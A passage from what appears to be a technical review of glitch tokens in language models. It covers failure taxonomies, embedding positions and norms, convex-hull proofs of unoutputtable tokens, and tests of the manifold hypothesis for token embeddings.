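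The phrases built from complete tokens might have been easier to repeat for other reasons, such as more familiar scripts. The different tokenization helps rule this out because it keeps the text the same. In four of the five models, failures fell by 35% to 98%, even though the new version used more tokens and the tokenizer would never produce it. So the text alone was not the main problem in those models.

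Command R is an exception and failed slightly more often after the change. Jang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary may have affected how well it learned its tokens, but they found no clear explanation. Incomplete tokens may not cause its failures, or it may also have trouble with the complete characters.

The experiment rules out a difference in the indicators, but not every difference in position. Jang and colleagues did not test whether incomplete tokens share a direction or lie in the same cluster. Even if the tokens do, their individual positions would not show which pairs fail. Testing each token separately could also miss the problem, because the unfamiliar combination appears only when two incomplete tokens are adjacent.

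Incomplete tokens account for only a small part of the failures in the full-vocabulary tests. Tang and colleagues included these tokens in the tests and scored the part of each one that could be read as text. Even if all 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1 8B failed repetition, they would make up only about a tenth of its 11,733 failures.

### Ordinary tokens in an unfinished prompt

A failure may not involve unusual tokens. In late July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes replied to an unfinished message by continuing the user's text. A typical prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash or three hyphens. Some websites turn three hyphens into a dash, so it isn't always clear which people typed.

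Tang and colleagues cite this case as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but their source, the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), explains it differently. Hruss thought that Opus 5 was behaving like a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Changing the prompt to "see the math proof below" made it write a proof. When users asked why it had written something, its replies consistently attributed the text to them.

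The same prompt could also produce a normal answer. In *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026), the model first replied that no file or text had arrived. When Nicholls retried the same prompt, he received a short biography of his late father. Later replies included mathematics, fragments of text and imaginary conversations, many based on details the model had saved from earlier chats. Opus 4.8 behaved the same way. From August 2, Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed something, but it had made no public comment.

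#### Which prompts caused it

The most systematic tests are in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin’s Nerdy Things, 2026). The blogger sent the model short strings with no other instructions and measured the length of the replies.

| Message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 |
| "---" | 1,326 |
| "___" | 666 |
| "--" | 96 |
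| "hi" | 34 |

In the formatting language Markdown, "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a dividing line. Two hyphens do neither, and the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. The HTML code for a dividing line did not trigger the behaviour either. This suggests that Opus 5 was treating certain Markdown symbols as the start of a document to finish.

Other tests support this explanation. When a message imitated the start of a file and ended with "layout: post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", turning the last word into "post_id" or "post_title". But a word cut off in ordinary prose did not cause the problem. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", the model replied in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete.

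Without any instructions, the model answered "---" with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, depending on its settings. When Austin's Nerdy Things added a line saying that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it produced no documents in 24 trials. When told only that it was a helpful assistant, the model still produced documents in 9 of 12 trials.

#### Why this is not a typical glitch token

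A token has the same input embedding in every prompt, so the position of "---" in embedding space can't explain why the behaviour disappeared when the instructions changed. That position could still be unusual, because context also affects how models respond to known glitch tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, since the company has not published the model's embeddings.

But there is little reason to suspect that the symbols have unusual vectors. Headings and dividing lines are common in the text that language models learn from, and several different strings had the same effect. Opus 5 also seems to have understood the symbols, because its replies continued them in the right format, but it was mistaken about who was writing. None of the three reports describes a failure to repeat or spell the symbols, so the reports don't show that any of the symbols is a glitch token in the behavioural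 sense.

The same blog also reports refusals that seemed to depend on a combination of ordinary words. Anthropic's system refused to answer the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" in all 12 trials. It never refused in 12 trials without the number, or in 12 others with "Blacksmith" in place of "Cartographer". Neither the number nor "Cartographer" reliably caused refusals on its own, so a search for one badly placed token would probably find nothing.

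## Does position predict whether a model evades, hallucinates or repeats?

No published study appears to have compared the positions of glitch tokens with the kinds of failure those tokens cause. Much of the variation between failures comes from the token's characters, the task and the model's training, and some comes from how researchers define the categories. The closest to a direct test is Watkins's experiment with invented vectors in GPT-J, which shows that position can change what a model writes, but not that it predicts which kind of failure occurs.

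### Five kinds of failure

Li and colleagues collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models that were current in 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the models' wrong answers separately, then compared their results and agreed on five categories. The table gives an example of each category and shows each category's share of the failures on the repetition task in three of the models.

| Symptom | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B chat |
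|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B turned "wurden" into "werden" | 2.1% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Stated incapacity | GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Hallucinated completion | GPT-3.5 turned " davidjl" into "justice" | 1.5% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Repetition of the question | GPT-3.5 answered "BundleOrNil" with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 16.2% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
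| Random characters | Mistral 7B turned "}}^" into "^^^^" | 80.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |

GPT-4 responds with an unrelated word, the behavior that made glitch tokens famous, in less than 1% of its failures on this task. The rates may differ in current models. Tang and colleagues tested ten newer models but reported only which tasks the models failed for each token, not what they wrote.

The boundaries between categories depend on judgment. Llama 2 7B spelled "atform" as "F-A-R-M-T-B", which has five of the six correct letters, and Li and colleagues list this as a hallucination. When text-davinci-003 was asked to repeat "cloneembedreportprint", it answered "clonenetesla", which they list as a spelling mistake. The taxonomy also has no category for insults, although text-davinci-003 produced one in their tests.

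### The characters in the token

The most common symptom depends by definition on the token's characters. Li and colleagues use the label "random characters" only for tokens without letters. When GPT-4 repeated "]!=" as "]=!=", they counted this as random characters, but they would have counted the same kind of slip in a word as a spelling mistake.

The share of glitch tokens made up entirely of punctuation and similar characters therefore affects the rates. That share averages 43% in the three OpenAI models, where random characters account for an average of 69% of repetition failures. In the four models that use Llama's tokenizer, the averages are 10% and 41%.

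The numbers for Llama 2 7B are hard to reconcile with the definition. Only 5% of its glitch tokens belong to the punctuation group, yet 29.7% of its repetition failures are random characters. Both figures can fit the definition only if repetition failures make up no more than about a sixth of the model's glitch tokens. More likely, Li and colleagues also applied the "random characters" label to some tokens with non-ASCII characters. They list those tokens as a separate type, which makes up 46% of this model's glitch tokens.

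A token's characters also influence the content of a wrong answer. Models often complete a fragment into a familiar word, as when GPT-3.5 turned "romatic" into "romantic". A researcher could predict many such answers from the token's string without looking at its vector.

### The task and its wording

A token's input vector is the same in every task, but the symptoms differ between tasks. Spelling mistakes rise from 1.9% of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task to 26.3% on the spelling task, while random characters fall from 72.4% to 46.8%. On the length task, every failure in every model is a hallucinated completion, because Li and colleagues classify all wrong numbers that way.

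Different tokens fail each task, so these rates don't show how the same token behaves in both, but individual examples do. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to spell "?????-?????-", it produced a row of question marks and hyphens. When they entered the string alone as a prompt, the model swore at them. The token's position cannot explain the difference, although it may help explain why neither answer was right.

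Wording can also affect whether a token fails at all. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) found 4,743 repetition failures in Llama 2 7B chat, or 15% of the tokens they tested. Li and colleagues used three tasks and a very similar request for repetition, but their results imply only about 2,300 glitch tokens in that model. Differences in scoring may account for part of the gap.

### The model and its post-training

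Models with the same tokenizer often fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues found overlaps of 34% between the two Llama 2 models, 41.8% between Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, and 65% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They don't define these percentages, but the Llama 2 figure seems to be the number of tokens that fail in both models divided by the number that fail in either. The two Llama 2 models share 1,070 glitch tokens, nearly half of each model's total. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about 160.

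We can therefore predict a good deal about which tokens will fail from the string and the tokenizer, but far from everything. We can infer less about symptoms from the overlaps, because Li and colleagues don't report whether a shared token caused the same kind of failure in both models. Given " davidjl", GPT-3.5 produced "justice", while Willison reported "jndl" or "JDL" from GPT-4.

Such differences don't count against position as a predictor, because the token may lie somewhere else in each model's embedding space.

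Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has a clearer effect on evasions. GPT-4 was the only one of the seven models that answered that it could not do the task, in 1.0% of its repetition failures and 2.7% of its spelling failures. One of Li and colleagues' two examples is the offensive word, which GPT-4 must have recognized to refuse it. Their definition of a glitch token excludes refusals on safety grounds, so this example should not have counted.

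### What a direct test would need

Li and colleagues mapped Llama 2 7B chat's embedding space and coloured the glitch tokens by the characters they contain, not by the symptoms they cause. The map therefore can't show whether tokens that make the model hallucinate lie apart from those that make it repeat the question.

If the symptoms were added to the map, position could appear to predict them even if it had no effect of its own, because tokens with similar characters may lie close together and the characters partly determine the symptom. A fair test would be to compare tokens of the same type, on the same task and in the same model, and check whether position still improves the prediction.

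### Definitions of points that are not tokens

In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins took real tokens and changed their positions directly. GPT-J correctly defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike, but as Watkins moved the token's vector farther in one direction, the definition became circular and then became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving vectors in random directions had similar effects.

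Watkins then sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid. He inserted each point into the embedding table as if it were a token and asked GPT-J to complete the sentence "A typical definition of '…' is". He sorted the answers into themes by searching for keywords.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group or organization |
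| About 1 | Members of groups, people with authority, states of being |
| 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or sharp things, often made of metal, cloth or stone |
| Over 500 | A member of a group with some common characteristic |

The average token lies at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, but the definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well beyond any real token. Near the centroid, where many of GPT-J's strange tokens lie, the definitions were vague and nearly uniform.

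#### Distance or direction?

Distance from the centroid does not by itself determine GPT-J's answer. Real tokens lie about as far from the centroid as the random points at distance 1, but GPT-J can define the real token " hatred" and gives only vague definitions of the random points. The direction from the centroid must therefore matter too. Watkins later moved real tokens towards and away from the centroid in *Mapping the semantic void II* and varied direction in *Mapping the semantic void III*.

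Several readers pointed out that GPT-J applies layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. This makes the vector's direction from the origin more important than its length, and Watkins's procedure changes both. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and in 4,096 dimensions a random step from the centroid is almost at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. A step of length r therefore turns the vector by about arctan(r/1.718), which is 3° for a step of 0.1, 30° for a step of 1 and 80° for a step of 10.

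Much of what looks like an effect of distance could therefore be an effect of direction. Watkins's results near the origin support this. At the origin, GPT-J gave the usual definition about a member of a group, but its answers varied at random points only 0.05 away. Normalization can explain the change, because it greatly enlarges even a tiny vector, which lets the vector's direction affect the output. Distance from the centroid cannot, since it is about 1.72 for all these points.

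Direction can't explain the results at the largest distances. Between distances of 100 and 500, the angle changes by less than 1°, yet the definitions become much more uniform. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, without normalizing that vector first, so the additions may change a very long vector too little.

Readers also corrected Watkins's description of the embedding space. They pointed out that in high dimensions, a simple random cloud of points looks like a thin shell from almost any reference point. Watkins had found that the tokens form one thin shell around the centroid and another around the origin, and had taken this as a sign of unusual structure. He accepted the correction, which doesn't affect the definitions GPT-J produced.

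#### The same answers without an unusual vector

The wording of the prompt mattered most near the centroid. When Watkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", and none mentioned groups. When the prompt mentioned the Oxford English Dictionary, 95% were "to be" or "to have". At larger distances, the three prompts gave similar answers.

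A more serious problem is that GPT-J gives one of the standard answers even when there is nothing to define. When Watkins left the space between the quotation marks empty, the model wrote "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to GPT-4's base model told him that it did the same. The follow-up *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* used the same kind of empty prompt and found some of the same oddly specific themes in other models. The vague definitions may therefore be what a model writes when it has no information about a word, whatever the reason.

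This weakens Watkins's argument about GPT-3. When he asked GPT-3 to define glitch tokens, it called " SolidGoldMagikarp" a person outside the dominant culture and " davidjl" a person who is not Jewish. These answers resemble GPT-J's definitions of random points, so Watkins suggested that the tokens lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid. But GPT-3 might give similar answers for any token it had learned nothing about, wherever its vector lay.

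### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* examined V3, a newer model, and r1, a version of V3 trained to reason before answering. The writer removed tokens with nonstandard characters, including nearly all the Chinese ones, which left 70,698 of about 128,000. The writer then used two slightly different prompts to ask V3 to repeat each remaining token, and explored the failures by hand.

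| Token | What the models wrote instead |
|---|---|
| "CHANTABILITY" | "MERCHANTABILITY" |
| " Nameeee" | Arrows, emoji or "MR" |
| "everydaycalculation" | Names like "percentcalc" and "VisualFractions" |
| "kasarangang" | "°C" or "temperature" |
| "referentziak" | A word that fits the context, a copy of the previous word or nothing |

Some of these answers preserve part of the meaning. "Kasarangang" is Cebuano for "moderate", and the writer suggests that the Cebuano Wikipedia often uses it to describe temperatures. If so, the model learned something about the token's usual context but not how to write the token. It seems to have learned almost nothing about "referentziak" and guessed from the rest of the prompt.

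Context also affected the answers for " Nameeee". When the writer asked who "John Nameeee" was, the answers included John McCain and John the Baptist. Here too, position might explain at most why the model had to guess.

R1 showed different symptoms from V3. When a prompt contained only an English glitch token, R1 usually either answered an arithmetic question that nobody had asked or treated the token as the marker that ends its reasoning. R1 is built on V3, so the two models' input vectors may be very similar. If they are, the additional training changed the symptom while barely changing the token's position. DeepSeek has published both models, so researchers could compare the vectors. The post's writer did not examine the embeddings and only guessed that tokens like "referentziak" lie near the special markers, which caused similar failures.

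Fan and colleagues found more failures in a later version of V3. It repeated "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc" and gave its length as 2 instead of 9. It spelled "ispiele", the end of the German word for "examples", as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The model may have partly understood the fragment, but "example" is also an obvious guess for an unknown string. Llama 2 13B spelled "Einzelnachweise", the German for "individual references", as "E-x-a-m-p-l-e".

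Endless repetition is even harder to interpret. Both DeepSeek models sometimes fell into loops when the conversation contained no glitch tokens. A loop is therefore weak evidence of a glitch token, and this applies to the loop in a GPT-6 bug report that Tang and colleagues cite.

### GPT-oss and GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss, which shares a tokenizer with GPT-5. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke used these weights to look for glitch tokens in both models. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Under Li and colleagues' taxonomy, this would probably count as a hallucination, although the two words are close in meaning.

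Finke examined embeddings, mainly their norms. About 936 tokens had norms near 2, as expected for tokens unseen in training. Nearly all were reserved tokens or single bytes, including F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8. But some strange tokens had norms of around 200, among the highest in the vocabulary. Many were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke also found that tokens with high norms lie far from the centroid and that, on average, their vectors point in more similar directions.

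He took the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked several models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. His results cover 49 tokens.

| | GPT-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all four times | 10 | 18 |
| Correct one to three times | 13 | 12 |
| Never correct | 26 | 19 |

GPT-oss-120b is the important case because Finke believed the norms came from this model. All 49 tokens have high norms, but the model understood some perfectly and others not at all, so a high norm is not enough to predict failure. Finke did not test tokens with ordinary norms for comparison. The directions or neighbours of the embeddings might still separate the tokens the model understood from those it did not.

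The norms of the tokens that the models never recognized suggest that these tokens were in the training data, although Finke concluded that they probably weren't. Tokens that almost certainly never occurred have norms near 2, and these tokens don't. The models may have seen these phrases in contexts that revealed little about their meaning. Finke found some of the recognized phrases on GitHub in spam and in lists of strings to block, and phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448). He scored the answers only as right or wrong, so we can't tell from his data whether norm is related to the kind of mistake.

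## Can a token's position make it impossible for the model to say it?

A model cannot output a token whose output vector lies inside the region enclosed by other tokens' output vectors. This has a short proof, and it is the only case in which a token's position guarantees a failure. But nobody has shown that any well-known glitch token meets this condition, and in GPT2-small none of them do.

### The proof

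A model scores token i by the dot product h · oᵢ, where h is its final state and oᵢ is the token's output embedding. Suppose that one token's output embedding, o₀, is a weighted average of the others:

o₀ = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₙoₙ

No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

h · o₀ = a₁(h · o₁) + a₂(h · o₂) + … + aₙ(h · oₙ)

The token's score is therefore the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so at least one other token always scores as high or higher. A tie for the top score is possible only if all the tokens with positive weights have the same score. Except in a tie, a model that always picks the top-scoring token will never pick this one, regardless of the prompt or what happens in the earlier layers.

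The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose four tokens lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and a fifth lies inside it at (0.2, 0.1). The table shows one set of weights on the corners that gives the fifth token's position, and the scores when h is (2, 1).

| Token | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
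|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 3 | 0.99 |
| (1, −1) | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.22 | −1 | −0.22 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.18 | −3 | −0.54 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.50 |

The fifth token's score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the total. Although this h points in the direction of the fifth token, the corner at (1, 1) scores higher, at 3. No other h puts the fifth token ahead of every corner either, because for any h = (x, y) the best corner scores |x| + |y|, while the fifth token scores at most 0.2|x| + 0.1|y|.

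### When the proof applies

The proof is about output embeddings. Unless the model's input and output embeddings are tied, finding a token's input vector inside the convex hull of the other input vectors doesn't show whether the model can output that token.

It also assumes that the model always picks the top-scoring token. Chatbots often sample from the probabilities instead, so a token inside the hull can still appear, though its probability can never exceed 50% because some other token is always at least as likely. In the example, the fifth token has a probability of about 7% when h is (2, 1), and at most about 20% for any h.

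Finally, the proof assumes that a token's score is just the dot product. Some models also add a bias, which is a fixed number for each token. If the fifth token had a bias of 1 and the corners had none, it would have the highest score whenever h was close to zero. Land and Bartolo note that GPT-J and Phi-2 have such a bias.

### Stolen probability

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that if a word lies inside the convex hull of the embeddings, some word on the hull's surface is always at least as likely. They called this the stolen probability effect. If "America" were inside the hull, a model could not give it a high probability even after "the United States of".

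"Stolen Probability" tested for the effect in two kinds of small language model, AWD-LSTM and Mixture of Softmaxes. In an AWD-LSTM with 50 dimensions, it classified 6,155 words as interior. It recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text, then averaged the top 500 words in each group. The average was 0.004% for interior words and 44.3% for the rest. A trigram model, which predicts words by counting three-word sequences and has no embeddings, reached 20.7% for the interior words, so their low probability in the AWD-LSTM was not simply due to their being hard to predict.

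The number of interior words is less reliable. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method and adjusted it until it classified at least 1,000 words as interior. This method would therefore have found interior words even in a model that had none. With 200 dimensions, the supposed interior words in the Mixture of Softmaxes reached an average of 40%, suspiciously close to the 50% ceiling.

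### An exact test

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test and applied it to larger models. They call a token "unargmaxable" if no final state gives it the top score. Token t can win if some h satisfies the following inequality for every other token i, where b is a token's bias:

(oᵢ − oₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0

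Each inequality restricts h to one side of a boundary. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can determine whether any h satisfies all of them.

The exact test is slow to run on a whole vocabulary, so Grivas and colleagues first run a quicker search. It starts with h equal to the token's own vector. If another token scores higher, the search reflects h across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. Only tokens that never score highest in this search are given the exact test.

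Of 143 translation models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, with at most 184 in any one model. These tokens were mostly rare fragments and single characters. None of the seven language models, including GPT2-small, had any. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports the same result for two more language models, using the same code.

In theory, a model with few dimensions doesn't have to place any tokens inside the hull. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that two dimensions are enough for a model to identify the most likely token correctly. For example, if all the tokens lie on a circle around the origin, each one gets the highest logit when the hidden state h points at it.

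The result for GPT2-small matters most here because its vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the other famous glitch tokens. In Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test, the model failed on 67 of 85 strange tokens. For each of these tokens, some final state would give it the highest score, so a position inside the hull can't explain the failures.

### The Interior Conjecture

In February 2023, *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* proposed the Interior Conjecture, which is that the tokens GPT models can't repeat lie inside the hull. This was a natural guess because Rumbelow and Watkins had found many of these tokens near the centroid.

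The writer could not compute the hull for 50,257 vectors with 4,096 dimensions each. A token inside the hull should never score highest, so the writer instead drew 3 million random values of h and recorded which of GPT-J's tokens scored highest for each.

| | Never came first | Came first at least once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weird tokens | 85 | 48 | 133 |
| Other tokens | 425 | 49,699 | 50,124 |
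| Total | 510 | 49,747 | 50,257 |

Of the weird tokens, 64% never came first, compared with 0.8% of the others. The 48 weird tokens that came first at least once can't be inside the hull, so the conjecture is false for at least a third of the weird tokens. The other 85, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", may be inside, but the test did not prove that any token was.

A token just outside the hull can win only if h points in a narrow range of directions. If the fifth token in the example moves to (1.1, 0), just outside the square, it wins only when h is within about 6° of its direction, or 3% of all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the share can be far smaller. If a token won in one direction out of 30 million, 3 million random tries would miss it about 90% of the time. Grivas and colleagues' quick search found no winning state for 173 tokens in a German-to-English translation model, but their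 exact test showed that all of them could win.

Random directions are especially unlikely to give the highest score to a token near the centroid. As a rough model of GPT-J, suppose the ordinary tokens lie 1 unit from the centroid in all directions. Along a random direction, a typical token extends about 1/√4096 units, or 0.016, and the farthest of the 50,000 extends about 0.066. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from the centroid, so an ordinary token would usually score higher even if the random direction pointed straight at " SolidGoldMagikarp". A carefully chosen direction that avoids the ordinary tokens might still give it the highest score.

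The writer ran the same test on 50,257 random vectors for comparison, and each came first at least 16 times. This rules out chance as the cause of the zeros. But the random vectors had about the same length, so the comparison can't distinguish tokens inside the hull from tokens that are merely close to the centroid.

Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never came first, even though GPT-J could hardly write without these characters. The writer speculated that the model had learned not to predict these tokens because the tokenizer usually merges the characters into longer ones.

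A more likely explanation is that the test used the wrong vectors. The post's proof assumes that a model uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, but GPT-J uses two different matrices and adds an output bias. The post mentions only "token embeddings", apparently meaning the input embeddings. If so, GPT-J might easily write even a token that lay inside their hull. Applying Grivas and colleagues' exact test to GPT-J's output embeddings and biases would show whether any of the 133 tokens are impossible for it to output.

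### Close to the centroid or inside the hull?

A token can be inside the hull without being near the centroid. In the square, a token at (0.99, 0) is almost at the edge but can never have the highest logit.

A token can also be near the centroid without being inside the hull. Suppose four tokens lie on a line at (−10, 0), (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0), and a fifth lies at (0, 0.1). The fifth is by far the closest to the centroid, but when h is (0, 1) it scores 0.1 and the others score 0. With thousands of dimensions, a token has many more directions in which it might stick out. Grivas and colleagues found that 10,000 random vectors should include no unargmaxable tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions.

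A small norm is an equally poor guide to how probable a model can make a word. In a model with 100 dimensions, Demeter and colleagues compared interior words with other words of similar norm. The interior words reached an average maximum probability of 1.4%, compared with 4.1% for the others.

### What the proof leaves unexplained

A model that can never output a token may still be able to write the same string. It could produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" from several shorter tokens, just as it can spell a word that has no token of its own. To explain why a model fails to do this, we need to know how it processes the token as input.

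The proof applies only to which tokens a model can produce, not to how it reads them in a prompt. An output vector inside the hull would prevent ChatGPT from producing " SolidGoldMagikarp", but would not cause it to misread the token as "distribute".

### A rival explanation

Land and Bartolo describe a direction that unseen tokens share, pointing away from a constant component of the final states. This would place those tokens on the outside of the hull.

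Suppose every final state h that a model produces has the form (3, y), with y between −1 and 1. An unseen token at (−6, 0.2) then scores about −18, far below any of the four corner tokens. The token is not inside the hull, because it lies farther to the left than any other token, and it would have the highest score by a wide margin if h were (−1, 0). But the model never produces such a state, so the token would pass Grivas and colleagues' test and still never appear.

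*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* similarly distinguishes "unspeakable" tokens from those that are merely hard to speak. Grivas and colleagues also warn that some tokens may be hard for a network to produce even though they are possible in theory.

Several findings about output embeddings fit this explanation. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the logarithm of a token's probability varies roughly linearly along a direction that the output embeddings share. In GPT-2, part of the constant component comes from the last normalization step, which adds the same vector, β, to every final state and so changes the score of token i by oᵢ · β whatever the prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with a more negative oᵢ · β tend to have lower probabilities.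 Unlikely tokens also tend to have longer output vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 suppresses them by placing them in the middle of the embedding space.

McCormick (2025) notes that GPT-2 has a built-in tendency to favour or avoid each token. It most strongly avoids many word fragments and very rare tokens, including "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp".

#### When unseen tokens become indistinguishable

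If many unseen tokens share a direction, a model may also struggle to tell them apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that the output vectors of two unseen tokens move closer together under certain conditions. With plain gradient descent and weight decay, each training step multiplies the distance between them by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the maximum length of a final state, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on the training examples. The distance must shrink whenever p is below λ/r². If λ is 0.1 and r² is 1,000, the distance shrinks once the model gives both tokens a probability below one in 10,000 on all of those examples. The proof requires final states to have limited length, which layer normalization ensures.

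Most language models are trained with AdamW, which the proof does not cover, so Lazić and colleagues tested AdamW experimentally. They trained small models on logic problems and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. Even without weight decay, the vectors of these tokens became much more alike than the other tokens' vectors, especially with layer normalization. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens deliberately left unused.

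Two tokens with nearly identical output vectors get nearly identical scores. If their vectors are (−6, 0.2) and (−6, 0.1) and the final state is (3, 1), their scores differ by only 0.1. Even if a prompt raised both scores above every other token's, the two tokens would have nearly equal probabilities.

In models with tied embeddings, unseen tokens also have almost the same input vectors. Lazić and colleagues found that models struggled with logic problems that used unseen tokens to name different variables. Similar vectors might also explain why some models answer one glitch token with another. They would not explain the answer "distribute", which is a common word with its own well-trained vector.

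## Do singular points in the embedding space mark unstable behaviour?

No published study appears to have measured whether singular points make a model unstable. The idea comes from *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025), which argues that token embeddings do not form a smooth surface. The paper predicts that a prompt containing a token from one of the irregular, or singular, points will get a less stable answer than a prompt with the same meaning but without that token. It derives this from geometry and a theorem, without prompting any models. Most of the GPT-2 tokens it flags are ordinary words, and none of the famous glitch tokens is on its lists.

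A token's norm and its distance from the centroid both measure its vector against a fixed point. Robinson and colleagues instead look at how other tokens are arranged around that token, so a token with a typical norm could still be irregular.

### Manifolds and singular points

A manifold is a space that looks flat when you zoom in far enough on any point, with the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold because any small patch looks like a flat sheet. The local dimension is the number of dimensions near a given point. If you attach a wire to the ball, the local dimension is 2 on the ball and 1 on the wire. The place where they meet is a singular point, since its surroundings look like neither a sheet nor a line.

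Because a vocabulary is a finite set of points and has no surface of its own, Robinson and colleagues treat its tokens as a sample from an underlying space and ask whether that space could be smooth.

### Counting a token's neighbours

If tokens cover a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of tokens inside it. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. In d dimensions, the number of tokens N within radius r of a given token grows as rᵈ, so

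log N(r) = constant + d × log r

If the embedding space is a manifold near a token, then plotting log N against log r, where N is the number of tokens within distance r of that token, gives a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. Robinson and colleagues draw this plot for every token and reject the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly, at the 0.001 level.

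For the token "#" in GPT-2, the line is straight and its slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the number of neighbours by about 1.7. The line for "$" bends twice, at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, which suggests that its surroundings don't have a single dimension. Robinson and colleagues chose these tokens only to illustrate the method, and neither bend for "$" is significant at the 0.001 level.

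A bend doesn't always mean a singular point. On a long, narrow ribbon, which is smooth, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the radius until the circle reaches the edges, and then in proportion to the radius, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore run another test, which allows for ribbon-like spaces called fibre bundles. In a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so they reject the fibre bundle hypothesis only if the slope rises, as it seems to do for "$" at a radius of 4.0.

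Even a rise can have other causes. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth but sharply curved space could also fail their tests. The number of neighbours measures volume well only if the tokens are spread fairly evenly, so a dense group of tokens at one distance could bend the line even on a flat sheet.

### How many tokens fail?

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model trained for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The last column of the table shows how many tokens would fail the manifold test by chance at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

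| Model | Tokens | Fail the manifold test | Also fail the fibre bundle test | Manifold failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The numbers of failures are close to those expected by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, which should make chance failures rare, but they don't describe the correction. If the p-values are uncorrected, many of these tokens may not be irregular.

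Even then, chance is unlikely to explain the most extreme results. If all 50,257 results were due to chance, the smallest p-value would typically be about 0.00002, but the smallest in GPT-2, for the token " Xan", is about 0.00000003. The doubt is mainly about the many tokens just below the threshold.

Only about 0.12% of the tokens fail the manifold test, although passing it doesn't prove that the space around a token is smooth. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts that the whole space is not one smooth manifold but assumes that small groups of related tokens lie near a manifold or a few joined together.

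### Which tokens are irregular?

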